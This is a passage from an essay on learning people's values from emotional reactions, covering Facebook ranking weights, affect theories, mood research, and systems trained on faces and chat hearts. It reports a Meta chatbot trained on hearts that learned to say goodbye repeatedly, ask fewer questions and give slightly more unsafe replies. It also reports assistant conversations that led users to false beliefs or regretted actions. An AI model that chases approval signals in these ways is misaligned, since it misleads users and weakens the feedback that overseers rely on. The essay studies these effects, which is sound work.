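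These answers are stated preferences, and a quick "yes" or "no" after reading a tweet is not a considered judgement. The simulated feed drew on only about 20 tweets per person, half of which the algorithm had selected. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users generally.

Feelings can also change without any visible effect on behaviour. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports two experiments that varied how much partisan hostility people saw. Those who saw less rated themselves about 5 points less angry while using the feed, and those who saw more rated themselves about 5 points angrier. Neither change had a measurable effect on how many times a day people used the platform, so a company that looked only at usage would have had no reason to prefer one feed to the other. However, the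 difference in anger seemed to disappear once the experiments ended.

### Facebook's angry reaction

Facebook used anger more directly. In 2016, it added reactions such as "love", "haha", "sad" and "angry" to its "like" button. Two years later, it began ranking posts by how much "meaningful" interaction they would produce. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) report in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that a like was worth one point, any other reaction five, and a significant comment 30. The formula scored a post for a particular user by multiplying the probability of each interaction by its points, adding up the results and adjusting the total for how close the user was to the person who posted it.

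Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user has a 10 percent chance of liking a friend's photo of a coffee and won't respond to it in any other way. Ignoring the adjustment for closeness, the photo scores 0.10. She has only a 2 percent chance of liking a post about a politician's insult, but a 5 percent chance of clicking "angry", which counts five times as much as a like, so that post scores 0.02 + 5 × 0.05, or 0.27. The chance that she'll click "angry" makes the post more likely to appear in her feed.

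Facebook reasoned that a reaction meant more to people than a like. That may be true, since people have to feel something to bother leaving one. But the formula gave every reaction the same weight, so it didn't distinguish love from anger. Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, had once told a user who wanted a "dislike" button that she could use the angry face. An internal researcher pointed out in 2019 that using it this way would get people more of what they disliked.

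Facebook's "angry" reaction is also ambiguous. *Schadenfreude in the Digital Public Sphere* (2026) examined 17,395 Facebook posts about other people's misfortunes and found that 22 percent of the reactions were "angry", which it interprets as moral outrage. Someone outraged by a crime may be glad that a newspaper reported it or angry with the newspaper for its headline, and may want to see fewer such stories or more.

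By late 2019, Facebook's researchers had found that "angry", "haha" and "wow" reactions were more common on misinformation and toxic posts than on other posts about politics and health. In September 2020, the company cut the weight of "angry" to zero. It set "love" and "care" at two points, and "haha", "wow" and "sad" at one. The Washington Post later reported that with "angry" at zero, users saw less misinformation and disturbing content and were just as active as before.

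This fixed only part of the problem. Suppose the user also has a 1 percent chance of writing a significant comment on the political post. At the 2018 weight, that chance alone is worth 0.30, three times as much as the coffee photo. Facebook kept the weight of comments high in 2020, and Narayanan points out that divisive posts reliably get comments. Publishers and political parties had already adapted. Hagey and Horwitz report that one Polish party's social media team estimated that the 2018 change had shifted its posts from 50 percent negative to 80 percent negative.

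Facebook stopped using angry reactions mainly because of the posts they appeared on, without working out what the people who clicked them wanted. Clicking an X in the corner of a post is less emotional than clicking an angry face, but it shows much more clearly what the user wants. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes an internal analysis of this kind of negative feedback. Users gave it only about 0.5 percent as often as positive reactions. Even so, when Facebook used it to predict what people would dislike, users' ratings of whether posts were worth their time rose by 3.3 percent, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10 percent.

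### Should alignment start from feelings?

Sennesh and Ramstead (2025), in *An Affective-Taxis Hypothesis for Alignment and Interpretability*, argue that AI alignment should be based on affect, meaning how good or bad a person's state feels. They cite evidence that the brain doesn't have separate rational and emotional systems for evaluating things, and that affect is its core evaluative process. On this view, behaviour results from a mix of affect and beliefs. An AI system with a good model of how affect arises might be able to separate the two, which isn't possible from behaviour alone.

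Taxis is movement towards or away from something, as when a worm crawls towards food. Sennesh and Ramstead propose that affect evolved from this kind of steering, and that the brain came to use it to regulate the body's internal state. In a simplified form of their model, the signal that guides a worm at time t is

r(t) = d/dt log γ(z(t))

where z(t) is the worm's position and γ is the concentration of whatever attracts it there. The signal is positive when the concentration is rising and negative when it is falling. Because of the logarithm, only relative changes matter, so a rise from 1 to 2 produces the same total signal as a rise from 100 to 200.

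If human feelings worked like this, they would show whether things were getting better or worse, but not how good they were. A woman who had always been underpaid would produce no signal. An observer could still add up someone's feelings over time to compare her starting and ending situations, because the sum of the signal equals the change in log γ. This works only if her needs stay the same, and in the full model they don't, since food matters less after a meal.

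The evidence for the model comes mainly from *C. elegans*, a tiny worm. Sennesh and Ramstead chose it because it doesn't learn to associate events over time, so its movements reflect what it senses now. They acknowledge that a model of human affect would have to include such learning, as well as people's understanding of situations and of each other. A person's anger about a ruined project plan, for example, depends on all of these.

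The general idea that people evaluate things through affect could be right even if the model is wrong. It can account for the daughter who resents looking after her father, because she may expect to feel even worse if she abandons him. Sen's cases of commitment are harder to explain, since he thinks people can act on a principle even when they wouldn't feel worse off for ignoring it. Someone who thinks affect underlies all evaluation could reply that a faint feeling must be involved, but that is hard to test. Even if every judgement has a feeling behind it, an observer who sees one outburst learns about only one of those feelings.

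### Should alignment start from preferences at all?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think preferences are the wrong target, however one measures them. A person may have values she can't rank on a single scale. If a user wants feedback that is both honest and kind, there may be no fact about how much honesty she would trade for kindness, and so nothing for a reward model to learn. People's preferences also change with time and context. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an assistant should instead follow standards suited to its role, which the people it affects would negotiate and agree on.

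A user's anger would still matter under this proposal, because a good assistant pays attention to it, but it would not be decisive. If a user is furious that the assistant won't backdate her project plan to mislead a client, the assistant may understand exactly what she prefers and still be right to refuse.

This seems correct for requests that harm other people. It is less helpful in ordinary cases, because no general standard can settle whether a particular user minds having her headings changed. A good assistant would have to find that out from her. Agreeing on the standards is also difficult. Li warns that communities would have to do the work of articulating values, and some have far fewer resources for it than others.

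Li also describes a distinction between thin concepts, such as "bad", and thick ones, such as "cruel" or "honest", which indicate something about why a thing is good or bad. Angry messages often contain thick concepts. An assistant can learn much more from "You went behind my back" than from a thumbs-down, whether it is trying to infer a preference or follow a standard.

### The case for trusting choices

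Bernheim defends choices as the basis for judging people's welfare, arguing that measuring well-being directly raises serious conceptual difficulties. There is also a moral argument for relying on choices, which is that an assistant takes a decision away from a user if it overrules her choice because it predicts she would feel better with something else. It may also be wrong about her feelings, because expressions are unreliable evidence of them.

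People's choices also count in favour of products that critics dislike. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, in *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, describe a 2018 presentation in which a Facebook employee noted that people used the site less as soon as it stopped ranking their feeds. The employee still thought that ranking made the overall experience worse. Someone who trusts choices would reply that users can judge that better than an employee can.

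But the argument from autonomy applies to decisions, and lingering on a tweet for two minutes is barely one. It applies much more strongly to the accounts a user follows, the limits she sets on her screen time and the instructions she gives an assistant, because she chooses these deliberately. These choices can still conflict as her preferences change over time.

An assistant can respect a person's choice and still learn from the emotion that accompanies it. If the daughter says she resents spending another weekend looking after her father, the assistant can offer to find someone to take over on Saturdays and let her decide whether to accept.

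## Telling a passing state from a lasting value

Suppose a daughter tells an assistant that she resents spending another weekend with her ill father. Whether she still feels that way on Monday is weaker evidence of what she values than it may seem. Her resentment may come from something unrelated, such as a bad night's sleep, in which case it is weak evidence of how she wants to spend her weekends. But it may also come from the weekends themselves and still fade, as most strong feelings do.

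### Feelings from elsewhere and feelings that fade

Psychologists call an emotion integral if the matter at hand causes it, and incidental if it carries over from something else. If an assistant reformats a user's project plan without asking, the user's anger at the edits is integral to the question of whether she wants such edits, while anger left over from her commute is incidental. An outburst can easily contain both. Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues point out in *The Arithmetic of Emotion* (2016) that researchers have mostly studied the two separately and so know little about how they combine.

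Pham, in *Emotion and Rationality*, reviews evidence that people often attribute a passing emotional state to whatever they happen to be judging. *Incidental Emotions and Hedonic Forecasting* describes a theory that an emotion keeps affecting other judgements until the situation that caused it is over. A user waiting for a difficult email from her boss might be short with everyone until it arrives.

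Telling people where a mood comes from may help separate it from their lasting values. *The feeling of throwing good money after bad*, a paper about why people persist with losing investments, cites research in which a mood stopped affecting people's judgements once they learned its cause. In the best-known study of this kind, from 1983, Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore telephoned people on sunny and rainy days. People said they were less satisfied with their lives when it rained, unless the interviewer had first mentioned the weather.

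Later research suggests that moods distort people's overall judgements less than psychologists once thought. Lucas and Lawless (2013) found no reliable link between the weather and life satisfaction among more than a million Americans, and Yap and colleagues (2017) found mostly small or inconsistent effects in nine tests of whether mood changes life satisfaction ratings. But rating your life is quite different from replying to software that has just ruined your file, so these findings may not apply to such replies.

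Incidental anger can also be evidence about something other than its apparent target. The online essay *Generalized Hangriness* starts from the word "hangry", which describes people who are angry because they are hungry. A hangry man may be wrong that his friend is being unbearable, but his anger is still good evidence that he needs to eat.

To correct for an incidental emotion, an observer has to know which direction it biases judgment, and psychologists don't always agree on that. *Urgency Theory in the context of broader emotion theories* describes one theory in which good moods make people more careful with risks and another in which good moods make people over-optimistic.

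Ordinary intuition may not help either. In one experiment, 98 business students played a game in pairs. Each chose between a small, safe payment and a larger one that they would get only if their partner also took the risk. Some players had first written about a frightening experience, and their partners knew this. The partners estimated a 36 percent chance that a frightened player would take the risk, compared with 50 percent for players who had written about something neutral. In fact, 14 of the 16 frightened players took the risk, as did 10 of the 16 neutral ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The partners of frightened players tended to play safe, so those pairs earned about $18 between them, compared with $27 for neutral pairs.

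An integral emotion can be just as brief. Grimm and Mengel (2011), in *Let Me Sleep on It*, studied the ultimatum game, in which a player who refuses an offer leaves both players with nothing. People accepted fewer than 20 percent of low offers when they had to answer at once, but 60 to 80 percent after a delay of about ten minutes. Bosman and colleagues had earlier found no such effect after an hour's delay, so a delay may not always change people's decisions.

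The offers were just as unfair after ten minutes. Someone who refuses immediately may be acting on a lasting belief that people should divide things fairly, and someone who accepts later may still hold that belief but feel it less strongly. The change shows that the strength of the reaction was temporary, but not which answer better reflects what the person values.

### How people misjudge their other states

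The economist George Loewenstein uses the term "hot-cold empathy gap" for people's failure to imagine themselves in a different emotional state. Calm people underestimate how much anger, hunger or craving would change what they want. People also underestimate how much anger is affecting them while they feel it, and how differently they will see things once it passes.

In *The Heat of the Moment*, Ariely and Loewenstein (2006) asked 35 male students the same questions when they were sexually aroused and when they were not. The students answered on a scale from 0 to 100. When asked whether they would always use a condom with a new partner whose sexual history they didn't know, they averaged 88 when calm and 69 when aroused. When asked whether they would tell a woman they loved her to improve their chances of sex, they averaged 30 when calm and 51 when aroused.

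This was a small study of hypothetical behaviour, but a later experiment by Sayette, Loewenstein and colleagues (2008) found a similar gap in smokers. Smokers who were not craving a cigarette underestimated how much money they would want for delaying smoking during a later craving, while those who made the prediction during a craving did not. If the students' answers are right, the ones they gave while aroused are probably better predictions of what they would do in the moment. Few of the students would say that those answers also show what they value.

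Projection bias is the tendency to assume that your future tastes will resemble your present ones more than they will. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003) model it as

ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − α) u(c, s) + α u(c, s′)

Here c is an outcome, s is the state the person will be in when she gets it, and s′ is the state she is in now. Her prediction, ũ, mixes how much she will value the outcome then with how much she values it now. If α is 0, she predicts correctly, and if α is 1, she assumes she will always feel as she does today. Suppose a furious employee values leaving her job at 9 and will value it at 3 next month. With α at 0.5, she predicts 6. She expects to calm down but underestimates how much this will change the value she puts on leaving.

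Read and van Leeuwen (1998) asked office workers to choose a snack to receive in a week's time. Some would get it in the late afternoon, when they were likely to be hungry, and others just after lunch. In the late-afternoon group, 78 percent chose an unhealthy snack if they were hungry when choosing, compared with 56 percent if they had recently eaten. In the after-lunch group, the figures were 42 and 26 percent. People took their future hunger into account, but their present hunger also influenced their choices, even though it would pass long before the snack came.

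The effect also appears outside the laboratory, although it can be small. Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007) studied catalogue orders for winter clothing and estimated that customers were about 4 percent more likely to return an item if they had ordered it on a day that was 30 degrees Fahrenheit colder.

Calm people are not necessarily better judges. An office worker who has just had lunch and orders an apple for a hungry afternoon wrongly assumes that his current appetite will last, as does one who orders a chocolate bar for later because he is hungry now.

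People also mispredict which emotions they will feel. Woodzicka and LaFrance (2001), in *Real Versus Imagined Gender Harassment*, asked 197 women to imagine a job interview in which a man asked them sexist questions, such as whether people found them desirable. Of these women, 27 percent said they would feel angry, 2 percent said they would be afraid, and 68 percent said they would refuse to answer at least one question. The researchers then asked 25 other women the same questions in what appeared to be real interviews, and all of them answered every question. Afterwards, 40 percent said they had felt afraid and 16 percent said they had felt angry.

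Other studies suggest that people exaggerate how strongly events will affect them. Gilbert and colleagues (1998) found that junior academics expected to be much happier in the years after getting a permanent post than after being refused one, but people who had been through the decision were about equally happy either way. Levine and colleagues (2012) argue that part of this error comes from the questions, because people asked to predict their feelings think about the event, while people asked later how they feel in general may be thinking about something else. Psychologists still disagree about how large the remaining error is.

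### The same goals in a different order

An emotion might change someone's priorities without changing her goals. *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes artificial agents that work this way. Each agent moves around a simulated grid with the goals of getting energy, staying safe and achieving things. One part of the system has already learned how to act under any weighting of these goals. Another part learns which weights to use in each situation, and it is rewarded only for something broader, such as surviving for a long time. To survive, the agent may need to look for energy first and turn to achievements once there is no more energy to collect.

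Suppose a woman has two goals at work, security and respect. On a scale of 0 to 10, her job gives her 8 for security and 2 for respect, and resigning would give her 1 and 9. When calm, she puts 70 percent of the weight on security, so staying scores 6.2 and resigning 3.4. After her manager takes credit for her work, she puts 80 percent of the weight on respect. Staying now scores 3.2 and resigning 7.4, and she writes a resignation letter.

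An assistant that treats the letter as evidence of a lasting preference for resigning will be wrong by the next morning. If it ignores the letter completely, it will miss that she gets little respect at work, which was true before she got angry and will still be true after she calms down.

The idea comes from a psychological theory in which emotions regulate competing goals, but the experiments involve only artificial agents. The researchers do not claim to have a complete model of human emotion. In their system, training selects for changes in priorities that serve the agent's main goal. Anger may not serve a person's main goals nearly as well.

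### What calm can hide

People sometimes have reasons to keep quiet about what matters to them even when they are calm, so what they say when calm isn't always a reliable guide to their lasting values.

In *The Aptness of Anger* (2018), the philosopher Amia Srinivasan argues that anger can be apt even if it makes things worse for the angry person. She says an angry person thinks that someone did something he shouldn't have done, while a disappointed person thinks that things didn't go as she wanted. Anger is apt if the wrong really happened, the person is angry because of it, and her anger is proportionate. Srinivasan considers it an injustice in itself that people sometimes have to suppress apt anger because showing it would do them too much harm.

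Martha Nussbaum objects that anger usually includes a wish for payback, and payback doesn't undo the harm. She may be right that people shouldn't act on their anger, but we can still learn from it. If an assistant changes a user's layout without asking, she can be right that it should have asked even if she is wrong to want the product team fired.

Feminist philosophers have described how people avoid learning from anger. In *A Note on Anger* (1983), Marilyn Frye tells of a woman who had carefully adjusted her car's carburettor and got angry when a petrol station attendant started fiddling with it. He called her a crazy bitch. As Frye points out, he had changed the subject from what he was doing to her car to what was wrong with her. An assistant that attributes a complaint to the user's bad mood can change the subject in the same way, even if it is more polite.

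In experiments by Brescoll and Uhlmann (2008), people watched videos of job applicants describing how they had felt when something went wrong at work. Viewers gave angry men more status than angry women, and were more likely to attribute a woman's anger to her personality and a man's to the situation. A system that learned from such viewers which outbursts to take seriously would probably discount women's anger more than men's.

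In *The Epistemology of Anger in Argumentation*, Howes and Hundleby (2018) accept that anger can derail an argument but argue that it can also reveal people's goals, their biases and how deeply they disagree. If someone objects to a font, for example, their anger can show that the disagreement is serious when their words alone would not.

Some people may also say things in anger that they can't otherwise bring themselves to say. A blogger's essay about how people fight calls them truth-shouters and contrasts them with cutlery-loaders, who want to let off steam and grab whatever words are nearest. The second name comes from the film pirates who fire the ship's cutlery when they run out of cannonballs. The blogger adds that truth-shouters can still be mistaken, because they shout only what they believe is true. A reader brought the distinction into the discussion of machine learning by objecting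 that Armstrong's story of an alien who trusts emotional speech treats everyone as a cutlery-loader.

Some people shout "I hate this project" mostly when they mean it, while others shout it just as often when they don't. The distinction is informal, and the same person may do both, but it affects what an observer should believe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first kind of person shouts it in 60 percent of arguments if she hates the project and 10 percent if she doesn't, while the second kind shouts it in 40 percent of arguments either way. The words are then six times as likely from the first kind of person if she hates the project as if she doesn't, but they are no evidence from the second kind. If an assistant thinks a new user is equally likely to be either kind, it should treat the words as twice as likely if the user hates the project (50 percent) as if the user doesn't (25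 percent).

What an intimidated person says calmly may be less honest than what she says when upset. The women who answered sexist questions in a job interview would have looked cooperative to anyone reading a transcript. An employee whose manager can read her chats with an assistant might praise the new schedule every day and complain about it once, when she is too angry to be careful. An assistant that relied on what she usually says when calm would conclude that she likes the schedule.

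Waiting for an emotion to pass doesn't solve the problem of adaptation. The underpaid woman who is content with her salary is already calm, and she isn't hiding any dissatisfaction.

### Three tests and four hard cases

If neither calm nor angry people always reveal their values, an observer needs another way to tell a value from a mood. Three tests seem promising. A feeling might reflect a value if it recurs in different moods, if its strength is in proportion to what it is about, or if the person later endorses it. The table applies these tests to four invented cases.

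| Case | Does it recur across moods? | Does its strength fit its object? | Does she endorse it later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She resigns in fury when her manager takes credit for her work | One outburst can't show this | Her anger fits, but resigning may not | It may depend on how things turn out |
| She grieves for a friend | Often, but less as time passes | Yes | Yes, even when she feels it less |
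| She excitedly buys a piano at midnight | The excitement is gone by morning | There is no obvious standard | Perhaps, if she learns to play |
| She keeps getting angry with one colleague | Yes | It depends on what he does | Probably, whether or not he deserves it |

Recurrence is the easiest of these to check, and it helps rule out a single bad night. But it can be misleading when the cause of the mood also recurs. If the woman is angry after eight of her ten meetings with the colleague, and they always meet just before lunch, she may simply be hungry. An observer would need to know how she feels after pre-lunch meetings with other people. A recurring reaction can also come from prejudice. She might dislike the colleague's accent in every mood and be ashamed of this when she notices it.

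The opposite error is to treat brief distress as a sign that a person cared little. Bonanno and colleagues (2002) followed 205 older people from before the death of a husband or wife until 18 months afterwards, and about 46 percent had low levels of depression throughout. The philosopher Dan Moller, in *Love and Death* (2007), finds this kind of resilience troubling, because people who recover quickly may stop feeling the significance of what they have lost. But they may have cared as much as they thought, so a system that measured a value by how long distress lasted could underestimate how much many of them loved their partners.

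Testing whether an emotion fits its cause handles grief better, since losing a friend is a good reason to be very sad. It also separates the employee's anger from her resignation. Her anger may be in proportion to the wrong her manager did her, but whether she should leave depends on her savings and what other jobs she could get. However, the test needs a complete record. A furious message about a font change looks excessive unless the observer knows it was the fortieth unrequested change.

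A bigger problem is that someone has to decide how much anger is fitting. Frye's petrol station attendant thought a carburettor wasn't worth shouting about. If a designer or a language model sets the standard, the system may learn the designer's values instead of the user's. Many enthusiasms also have no standard at all, since nobody can say how excited a person ought to be about, for example, a piano.

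Later endorsement is attractive mainly because it leaves the decision to the person herself. But her later view depends on what has happened since. If she sends the resignation letter, she will probably be glad she wrote it if she finds a better job, but may call the same letter, written in the same anger, a moment of madness if she is unemployed for a year. Her view also depends on when she is asked. Someone who regrets the piano on a tired Monday morning may be assuming she will be that tired every evening.

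### Ratings at the time and regret later

Anthropic has published evidence about how users of its assistant, Claude, feel before and after acting on its advice. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that could disempower users by giving them false beliefs, leading them to value judgements that aren't really theirs, or prompting actions that don't fit their values. They define values as principles that guide a person across situations, which excludes shallow preferences that apply only in specific cases.

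A language model rated 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. According to Anthropic's summary, severe risk occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe risk was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at around 8 percent. It was also more common when users seemed vulnerable, for instance because of acute distress.

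Users mostly asked Claude for help with what to say to a partner or a relative. They accepted its draft with a word such as "perfect" and sent it. Some came back upset and wrote that they had "regretted it instantly" or that "it wasn't me".

Sharma and colleagues examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three harms received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average when there were signs that users had actually made value judgements or taken actions that weren't true to their values.

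The study doesn't follow anyone over time, so it can't show that people like such help at first and regret it later. It compares different conversations, and each rating covers a whole conversation. The low ratings also result partly from the method, because the researchers often identified a harmful action by the user's expression of regret. This would leave out anyone who regretted a message but never told Claude, and anyone who sent one and was right to be pleased with it. The high ratings do show that approval is a poor way to detect the risk.

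When users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, however, the share of thumbs-up ratings stayed above average, and most of these users kept believing instead of expressing regret. Some had ended relationships or lost money as a result. A user who now believes that her family is spying on her will probably endorse the angry message she sent them, and she may keep endorsing it for years, even when she is calm.

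## Training machines on people's emotional reactions

Developers train machines on several kinds of reactions, including thumbs-up ratings, facial expressions, heart emojis and complaints. Someone first has to turn these reactions into numbers, and that step largely determines what the machine learns.

### Learning from faces

The early experiments used faces. Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton (2016), in *Face valuing*, simulated a task for a prosthetic arm, which had to choose a grip for an object and then move towards it. If the user disliked the grip, they pressed a button, which sent the arm back to the start and gave the program a reward of −5, the only reward in the task.

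A webcam tracked 23 points around the user's eyebrows and mouth. The program started with no preset meaning for a smile. It used these points to learn a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow a given action when the face looks a certain way. If moving forward while the user frowned usually led to a button press, the estimate for that combination fell well below zero, while the estimate for moving forward while the user smiled stayed near zero if no press followed.

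In the hardest test, every object was new. Over 15 objects, the user pressed the button an average of 137 times with this program and 624 times with one that couldn't see faces. The program that could see faces had learned to switch grips until the user's expression changed, and then to move.

The face-reading program had not learned which grips the user liked. Its only input was the user's face, so it could not connect a grip with an object and would need another smile the next time. That is also why it had no difficulty with new objects. The comparison was slightly unfair to the other program, which identified each object by an arbitrary label and could not apply what it had learned to a new one. In simple tests with only two grips, the other program did better. All the results come from one trained user, whom the researchers had asked to be as expressive as possible.

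In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) analysed data from 498 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam. Each visitor had up to 15 minutes to train a program to play a version of Super Mario, pressing one key to praise what the program had just done and another to criticise it. The program used a method called TAMER, which learns to predict the trainer's feedback on each action and picks the action with the best predicted feedback. Because people take a moment to react, TAMER spreads the feedback from each keypress over the last few actions.

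Earlier studies found that people give a lot of feedback at first and then very little, and this study found the same. Facial expressions might supply the missing feedback, because people keep making them after they tire of pressing keys. The researchers told some visitors that the program would also learn from their faces, although it used only the keypresses. They showed some visitors a leaderboard with the scores of family and friends training their own programs in the same room.

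Afterwards, the researchers trained a neural network to predict from two seconds of video whether a visitor had pressed the key for praise or criticism. They tested it on people who weren't in its training data. It was right 66 percent of the time for visitors with neither the instruction nor the leaderboard and 78 percent for visitors with both, compared with about 50 percent for random guessing. Both the instruction and the leaderboard made people's faces more expressive.

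The researchers then replayed the recorded sessions with the network's guesses in place of the keypresses. In three of the four groups, the program learned only slightly more than it did from random feedback. In the most expressive group, it scored around 10 in the game, compared with around 20 when it learned from whether each real keypress was positive or negative.

The strength of feedback also mattered. Partway through, many visitors began to teach Mario things that earn no points, such as picking up mushrooms, and scores fell. Scores later recovered for programs that learned from the original feedback, in which several quick keypresses could add up to a stronger signal, but not for programs that learned only whether the feedback was positive or negative. Li and colleagues suggest training a network to predict the strength of feedback from faces, which seems sensible, since a grimace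 probably means more than a slight frown.

But the study doesn't establish whether facial expressions can replace key presses as feedback when people stop pressing keys. The network's data included faces only from around the moments when a visitor pressed a key, and people may look quite different in the long stretches when they don't. They may also be smiling at something other than the game.

### Learning from people who aren't teaching

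People in both of these experiments knew they were training a machine. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) recorded 17 people who knew only that the researchers were filming their reactions. These observers watched a simulated taxi drive around a grid, earning 6 points for picking up a passenger, losing 1 for hitting a roadblock and losing 5 for hitting a parked car. The observers' pay depended on the taxi's earnings, so the researchers had good reason to think they knew what each observer wanted. The experiments with Grace and Ethan had no such check on what people wanted.

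The researchers trained a network to estimate, from a short window of facial and head movements, which of the three rewards the taxi had just received. The window extended past the event because people often react late. To learn the task, the taxi considered all six ways of assigning the three rewards to the three kinds of object. After each event, it updated the probability of each assignment, m:

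P(m | q, x) ∝ P(q | x, m) P(m)

Here q is the event and x is the observer's reaction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the taxi hits a parked car and the network gives a 50 percent probability that the observer's face corresponds to a reward of −5, 30 percent to −1 and 20 percent to +6. The taxi multiplies the probability of each assignment by the network's probability for the reward that assignment gives to parked cars, then rescales. If all six assignments started out equally likely, the probability that parked cars are the worst thing to hit rises from one third to one half. The taxi uses the face as evidence about what the observer wants, whereas the prosthetic arm only learned which expressions came before trouble.

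Ten new people each watched a taxi that adjusted its driving to their reactions. Nine of the taxis earned more than one driving at random would. In seven sessions, the most probable assignment at the end was one that leads to the best driving.

The network's input came only from the observer, not the taxi, so the researchers could try it on another task. They filmed 14 of the original observers watching a robot arm sort cans from other rubbish, and used the network to rank eight recorded attempts by how pleased the observers looked on average. The ranking's agreement with the true one was 0.70, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Averaging over many faces usually helps.

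Six of the researchers tried a similar task. They watched an observer's face next to a disguised version of the taxi game and tried to rank the objects. Their average score on the same scale was 0.21, and only one, who scored 0.57, did clearly better than chance.

The observers sat alone in a room with nothing else to look at. At home, a person might be reading her email while a robot vacuums, and the robot would have to work out whether she was frowning at it or at the email. Cui and colleagues also warn that people who know a robot learns from their faces may put on expressions to steer it. In a hospital corridor, for example, one person might do this to make the robot get in everyone else's way.

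### Meta's experiment with hearts

Meta had much more data and a simpler signal. Users of its chatbot, Meta AI, can press and hold a reply to give it a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot on these hearts.

They chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts were more closely linked to whether new users stayed. Users who gave hearts to 10 percentage points more of the replies on their first day had 8 percent higher odds of being active in the second week, compared with 5 percent for thumbs-ups. This is only a correlation, and people who like chatbots may be more likely both to send hearts and to come back.

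Only about 0.1 percent of replies get a heart. The researchers put together a million replies, a tenth of them with hearts so that there were enough to learn from, and trained a reward model to predict whether a reply had received one. They tested it on ten versions of the chatbot that Meta had already tried on users, comparing the model's average score for each version's answers to 10,000 prompts with the change in hearts from real users. The two correlated at 0.95. Han and colleagues conclude that a company could use such a model to help decide whether to release a new version, as long as it also checks things like accuracy and safety.

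They then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight hearts received. All three also used a reward model for helpfulness, with a weight of 0.7, and one for safety, with a weight of 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Result | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from users | (baseline) | +9.7% | +28% |
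| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies in a safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Since hearts are so rare, a 28 percent increase means about 280 more hearts per million prompts. The true size of the smaller increase could be anywhere from under 1 percent to 19 percent.

Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4 percent with the lower weight and 16 percent with the higher one. These percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of such a score is arbitrary. The helpfulness model learned from comparisons under the Boltzmann assumption, so a difference in scores is easier to interpret as how often people would prefer one answer to another. If the scores are on the model's original scale, a gap of 0.25 means that people would prefer the baseline's answer about 56 percent of the time, and a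 gap of 0.07 means they would prefer it about 52 percent of the time.

The replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, but they did not get longer. The heart model's average score rose by 18 and 33 percent, more than hearts themselves did. That could mean the chatbots were exploiting mistakes in the heart model, although the difference is within the margin of error.

### Why goodbyes scored well

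Users often send a heart as they end a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, so the reward model scored farewells highly and the chatbot learned to produce them. The version trained with more weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who had typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

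In one case, a user greeted the chatbot partway through a conversation. The baseline asked how she was and whether she wanted help or a chat. A reply with a higher heart score told her it had been nice chatting and wished her a wonderful day.

A user who sends a heart at the end of a conversation may be thanking the chatbot for something it wrote ten messages earlier, but the training data link the heart to the chatbot's farewell.

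The reward model scored correct refusals too low, because people rarely send a heart when a chatbot turns them down, even if it was right to. Han and colleagues tried to filter out these cases with a safety classifier, but this barely helped, so they relied on the separate safety reward instead. Unsafe replies still became slightly more common.

Both problems arise partly because the reward model treats the absence of a heart as a negative example. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* separates two things that a reaction depends on:

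P(reaction) = P(she likes the reply) × P(she reacts, if she likes it)

A model trained to predict heart reactions can favor responses that fewer people like. Suppose 80 percent of users like a correct answer about tax, and 1 in 2,000 of those who like it sends a heart. Suppose also that 60 percent like a warm farewell, and 1 in 200 of those who like it sends a heart. The tax answer then gets a heart 0.04 percent of the time and the farewell 0.3 percent, so the model would score the farewell more than seven times as high.

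This probably also explains why hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. People already sent the most hearts in these conversations, so the reward model learned disproportionately from them, and warmth is a large part of what people want there. The reward model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, which would matter more for questions about subjects such as tax.

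The formula also shows when a lack of reaction is informative. If 60 percent of users like an answer and half of those copy it, the chance that a user who didn't copy it liked it is 0.3 divided by 0.7, or 43 percent. If only 1 in 200 of those who like it reacts, the chance that a user who didn't react liked it is still about 60 percent.

The paper's solution is to train two models together, one to predict whether a user likes a reply and one to predict whether she will react. When a user doesn't react, the method estimates how likely she is to have been satisfied and counts the reply as partly liked. The researchers tested this on three collections of rated answers, hiding some of the favourable ratings to imitate silent users. On one collection, rated by an AI model rather than by people, their reward model explained 52 percent of the variation in the ratings, compared with 15 percent for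 a model that treated silence as dislike.

Real users would be harder to model because their reactions reveal only the product of the two probabilities. A reply that most people like but few react to can look the same as one that few people like but most of those few react to. Telling the two cases apart requires a further assumption, much as Armstrong and Mindermann found with rewards and planners. The paper proves that its method is unbiased, but only if its estimates of who liked the reply and who was inclined to react are correct. When the researchers varied how often satisfied users react, the lowest rate they tried was one in ten, far higher than Meta's hearts would suggest.

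### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

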